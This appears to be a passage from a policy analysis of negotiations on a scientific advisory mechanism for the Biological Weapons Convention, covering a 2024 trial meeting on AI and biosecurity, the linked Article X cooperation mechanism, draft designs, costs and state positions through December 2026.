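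### A trial of the hybrid model

The InterAcademy Partnership and the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine simulated the hybrid model in a trial on artificial intelligence (AI). The organisers had planned a single meeting, but realised they needed two to cover both parts of the design.

More than 75 experts from 40 countries took part in the online round on 14 November 2023, according to the InterAcademy Partnership. The organisers ran the same agenda twice that day so that people in different time zones could join. Thirty-eight participants from 32 countries then met in Trieste on 27 and 28 February 2024, and the organisers invited another 20 people to observe online. Participants played the parts of chair, vice-chairs, rapporteurs and science adviser. One rapporteur came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran and one vice-chair from the US National Academies.

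The trial produced a report, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024). The participants considered AI-assisted protein design immediately relevant to the BWC, because tools for designing drugs might also help someone design toxins. They added that AI produces only digital designs, and that making a weapon still takes laboratories, equipment and skilled people. They suggested a temporary working group on AI and a primer for states parties, but did not attempt formal recommendations.

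Parts of the assessment soon became outdated. The participants said AI models could not come up with new research questions and hypotheses by reasoning, though they thought this limitation might ease. By 2026, AI systems were producing original research. A review body that could return to the subject only after five years would have left governments with badly outdated advice.

The organisers intended the online round to narrow the subject for the smaller group, but there is little sign that it did. The Trieste meeting discussed how AI might help or harm both security and international cooperation, a topic at least as broad as the original. According to its report, the discussion groups raised many of the same issues as the online meeting. The organisers attributed the overlap to the breadth of the subject, but it also suggests that someone needs to turn the first discussion into specific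 questions before the second begins.

The trial differed from the proposed design in other ways. Both rounds were by invitation, so the first was not truly open, and the 38 people in Trieste outnumbered the committee of 20 that Revill and colleagues describe. The science adviser drafted the report overnight, whereas the InterAcademy Partnership estimates that an established board would need about a month. The organisers had staff experienced in arranging visas, while the ISU would probably need help with this.

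The InterAcademy Partnership's *Draft Agenda Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* set aside time to ask participants whether the process was realistic and whether the online round had added value. The published assessment is mostly the organisers' own. They called the exercise compelling evidence that a hybrid is feasible and beneficial, and denied that the design was merely a political compromise. The evidence for feasibility is reasonable, since scientists from many countries discussed a difficult subject and accepted a common text within two days. The evidence for benefit is weaker, because the organisers did not run a single-stage meeting for comparison. A trial without governments also could not show whether states parties would reach consensus on a budget or on the rules for choosing topics and members.

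## What negotiators have done with the idea since 2022

In 2021 Revill and colleagues judged that a science mechanism was unlikely to win consensus except as part of a wider package. Two objections recorded in their survey support this judgement. One was that there should be no mechanism without verification, and the other was that the treaty should first have an institution for cooperation under Article X. A better design for the scientific body could not have met either objection, because neither concerns its design.

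### Objections from outside science

The demand for verification goes back to the collapse of the protocol talks in 2001. Governments that still want a binding protocol worry that smaller measures will take its place. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that some states parties likewise see voluntary transparency measures as a distraction from formal verification. Such a government also has a tactical reason to hold out, because once it accepts the science body it can no longer trade its agreement for verification.

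One reply is that verification would need scientific advice anyway. In 1993 a group of government experts identified 21 measures that might help to verify compliance, and according to CBW Events nobody has thoroughly examined the scientific and technical side since. A standing body could bring that work up to date. This is a good reason to have the body, but only a commitment to hold verification talks could satisfy a government that fears they will never start.

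The Article X objection rests on a bargain in the treaty. States parties gave up biological weapons and accepted controls on hostile uses of biology, and in return they have a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Some importing countries think exporters break this bargain when they refuse licences. A scientific body that drew attention to worrying technologies every year might give exporters more grounds for refusal. It could also point out discoveries that open up new cooperation, but countries without the money or equipment to use these discoveries would gain little from hearing about them. The obvious remedy was to create a way to support cooperation alongside the scientific body.

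Jean Pascal Zanders, in the 2021 analysis on The Trench, likewise expected other disputes to be a bigger obstacle than the body's format or cost.

### The decision of 2022

The Ninth Review Conference adopted the outline of such a package. It decided to develop the two mechanisms, one for science and one for cooperation under Article X, and created the Working Group to recommend how both should operate. It also asked the group to develop measures on seven topics, including compliance and verification. The conference gave the group 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

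Agreement on the Article X mechanism was key to the consensus, according to CBW Events. The science decision got through partly because negotiators cut detail from successive drafts in the final week until only the principle remained. They left the difficult choices to the Working Group, which also decides by consensus.

The two mechanisms have since become politically linked, and CBW Events judged in August 2025 that neither was likely to go ahead without the other. Drafters have also given them matching structures, each with a large body open to all states parties and a small one of 20 to 25 members. The same selection procedure may not suit both small bodies, because members of the cooperation group would represent governments, while members of the science committee should be independent.

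These events support the 2021 judgement. Governments had been proposing scientific bodies since the 1980s without success, and they agreed to the principle by consensus when it came with an Article X mechanism and a promise to discuss verification. But a single success cannot show which part of the package persuaded which government.

### The attempt to move early

During 2024, support grew for a special conference to adopt the two mechanisms in 2025, ahead of the other measures. The Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated a draft decision on 8 December 2024. On the second-to-last evening of the December session, Russia stopped the plan by offering an interpretation of the Working Group's mandate that the vast majority of states parties did not share. The Working Group ended the session without attempting a procedural report.

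The mandate allows a special conference to consider the Working Group's report once the group has completed its work and adopted the report by consensus. Read strictly, this could mean that the two mechanisms must wait for the rest of the group's work, but the separate paragraphs that created them contain no such condition. Thirty-nine states parties, mostly European but also including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set out their own reading in a joint paper. CBW Events thought Russia was using procedural objections to prevent a discussion of substance.

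Even without Russia's objection, a special conference would have had several issues to negotiate. When the Working Group returned to the science mechanism in August 2025, it still had to settle how to choose the small committee, what consensus should mean in a scientific report, and whether the body should cover verification. On cooperation, governments disagreed about whether contributions should be voluntary and whether countries receiving help should pay part of the cost.

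The failed plan was in effect a trial of a smaller package, and pairing science with Article X was not enough to get it adopted. At the August 2025 session, Iran insisted that the Working Group treat all elements of its mandate equally. By the end of that session, it was probably too late for a useful special conference because the 2027 Review Conference was too close.

### The design on the table in October 2025

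The chair's draft final report of 1 October 2025 set out the science mechanism in full. The mechanism resembles the hybrid that Revill and colleagues described in 2021, though the draft does not mention their study. According to CBW Events, negotiators moved towards a hybrid because it gives supporters of a small board and supporters of an open meeting most of what they each want.

| Part | Hybrid model (2021) | Draft of October 2025 |
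|---|---|---|
| Open body | One week a year, for government nominees and selected outside experts | Review Group, four days a year, with one expert per state party |
| Small body | Committee of 20, with one three-day meeting | Reporting Committee of up to 25, with two three-day meetings |
| Who selects the small body | The MSP chair, from national nominations | The Review Conference, from national nominations |
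| Who sets topics | Not specified | The Review Conference sets broad themes; the MSP may assign topics within them |
| Record of the open meeting | Factual report by an ISU official | Review by the group itself, by consensus and with minority views |
| Advice | Briefing materials, with recommendations where appropriate | Annual report with findings, recommendations and minority views, by consensus |
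| New ISU posts | One | Three |

The BWC Working Group's draft would make the open body less open than in the 2021 version. Governments would nominate all its members, and its sessions would be closed. Most outside observers would need the chair's written permission to attend and could submit their views only in writing. Scientists from academies or industry could contribute more easily through temporary working groups of up to 15 people, which the 2021 hybrid did not include. States parties would approve these groups by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless a state party objects, so one government could stop a group from examining a subject it wanted to avoid.

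In August 2025, Meyer suggested that the Review Conference's president should choose the committee's members, much as senior officials choose the scientific advisers of other treaties. Delegates received the idea well, but the October draft left appointments to the conference as a whole, after consultations, which creates another opportunity for states to block them. Many delegates also doubted that the BWC's three regional groups, which date from the Cold War, could produce a balanced committee, and Russia adds a complication by calling itself a "Group of One". The most common suggestion was to use the UN's five regional groups instead.

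The draft sets out who would choose topics, which the 2021 hybrid left open, and gives governments most of the control. The Review Conference would set broad themes by consensus, although the experts could propose specific topics. The experts would also prepare a broad study for each Review Conference of what new science means for the treaty, which would give them some room to raise subjects that governments had overlooked.

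The rule on reports is harder to assess because delegates have not agreed on what consensus means. CBW Events points out that academics often use the word to mean broad agreement, while diplomats mean that nobody actively disagrees. A report with minority views fits the academic meaning well, but under the diplomatic meaning the experts might spend their few days in Geneva negotiating the wording.

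Assessed contributions would pay for the meetings, the committee members' participation and the new staff. At the prices in the 2021 study, three posts would cost about $566,000 a year and the committee's travel about $146,000. The draft also provides for interpretation, which the 2021 estimate left out. Ten days of interpretation at roughly $47,000 a day would add about $470,000. The total would be nearly $1.2 million, about three times the 2021 figure for the hybrid. It would also be more than half of the treaty's annual budget, which was around $2 million in 2025. The actual cost may be lower, because another part of the draft creates only three new posts to cover both mechanisms and several other tasks.

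The ISU estimated that the package's proposed talks on verification, at 20 days a year, would cost about $600,000, excluding staff. CBW Events put the cost of the whole first phase at two to three times the current budget. A package may attract more supporters than a science body alone, but finance ministries have to approve a much larger sum.

### Where governments stand

**Russia** has not rejected the idea of a science mechanism. It submitted a paper on the subject in 2023 and another, on the mechanism's fundamental principles, in August 2025. Its objections in meetings have often concerned procedure. It disputes how observers may take part in the MSP, which therefore could not adopt its rules of procedure in 2023, 2024 or 2025 and held no substantive discussion in those years. The October draft relies on the MSP to appoint the mechanism's chair, assign topics and receive reports, so the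 dispute could seriously harm the mechanism by leaving its scientists with no functioning body to advise.

**Iran** has argued over substance for longer. According to CBW Events, it used the consensus rule to considerably weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences. In December 2025 it suggested that new biological developments with a significant chemical aspect should fall outside the BWC, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers them. If governments applied the same logic to the chemical treaty, such developments would fall outside both treaties. Specialists are moving towards a wider scope. Khotcholava (2026), for example, argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover everything from AI-enabled risks to threats against agriculture and materiel.

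Other Non-Aligned states tend to stress the benefits of science, while Western states stress its risks. At the August 2025 session neither side criticised the other's emphasis, which suggests that the disagreement recorded in the 2021 survey had become easier to manage. Diplomats from Pakistan and India have led several of the small groups seeking compromises. The harder question for these countries is what the Article X mechanism will be worth. India pointed out in August 2026 that negotiators had started with a fund based on assessed contributions and switched to voluntary ones to win consensus.

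**China** delivered a joint statement on science with Brazil and Pakistan in August 2025. That November it published a policy paper calling for a legally binding protocol with effective verification. It therefore seems to have good reason to want science and verification in the same package, but CBW Events does not list it among the countries that have blocked consensus. China has also pressed for recognition of the Tianjin guidelines, which are voluntary principles for scientists' codes of conduct.

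The United States has changed its position on some of these points. It championed the Tianjin guidelines in 2022, refused in December 2025 to endorse them unless others were mentioned too, and proposed deleting them in August 2026. It has also opposed references to geographical and gender balance among the experts, and in August 2026 it was the only delegation not to join a consensus on that text. On verification, it wants talks to focus on the treaty's first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy stocks, while many others want a broader scope. President Trump has separately proposed an AI system for verifying the treaty.

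European states supplied most of the signatures for early adoption of the mechanisms, but they have been more cautious about funding cooperation. Sweden's delegation, like Canada's, had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the European Union could not be a donor. These are ordinary concerns for a donor, but they reduce the value of what Non-Aligned countries would receive in exchange for the science body and other security measures.

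### From February to December 2026

Delegates ran out of time at the December 2025 session before they reached the annex on the science mechanism. They took it up in February 2026, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes. They agreed that the committee should have up to 25 members and that assessed contributions should fund their participation. Temporary working groups could draw on both assessed and voluntary contributions.

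Under one selection proposal, the mechanism's chair would compile a list of candidates in consultation with governments, and the Review Conference would adopt it as a whole. But only the Review Conference can create the mechanism, so there would be no chair to prepare the first list. Delegates also disagreed about what should happen if a Review Conference failed to agree on its tasks. Some wanted the next Meeting of States Parties (MSP) to take over, as one did after the 2016 conference, while others wanted to keep the MSP's powers narrow.

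Inexperience may have slowed these talks. Diplomats change posts every few years, and CBW Events estimated that only a handful of those present had taken part in the briefings on scientific advice before the 2022 conference. UNIDIR was still holding dialogues on the subject in 2026.

In August 2026 negotiators agreed on a compromise over the reporting schedule. Some had wanted annual reports, while others wanted only the five-yearly Review Conference to consider reports. The Review Group would report to states parties every year, and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. This avoids the delay that Revill and colleagues criticised in the older system, although governments could still put off acting on a report until the next conference. Delegates also agreed on how to replace committee members who leave early and on the text about the Review Group's topics.

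By the end of that session, negotiators had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the whole draft, by the ISU's count. The figure overstates how close the talks were to success, because governments can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the full report fails. On the opening day, several declined to confirm text they had accepted in informal consultations. At a later meeting, according to a United Nations transcript, Meyer pleaded for compromise: "No more my capital wants, my delegation wants." Meyer had already set aside the role of consensus and the powers of the MSP, two questions on which the science mechanism depends.

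Delegates also disagreed about transfer controls, a dispute that is decades old. Exporting countries want the final say over what they sell, and some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. India and Norway led talks on the subject, and delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions after rewriting it to recall what earlier Review Conferences had said, but one of its two sub-paragraphs remained open as of August 2026. The text belongs to the cooperation mechanism, but pairing that mechanism with the science body made agreement possible in 2022, so the dispute could hold up both.

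Some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether another forum might work better. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, thinks the obvious choice is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody would need to balance two mechanisms. But science advice there would probably focus on investigating alleged attacks, and countries that care most about cooperation would have little reason to support the move.

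The Working Group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that artificial intelligence could dramatically increase the threat from biological weapons, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reported that day. The group had until 11 December to agree on its report. The MSP was due to meet from 14 to 16 December and choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. That conference would have to adopt the mechanisms by consensus. Meyer had warned in August that if it merely started another process, governments might have to wait until the next one, expected in 2032, to put the results into effect.
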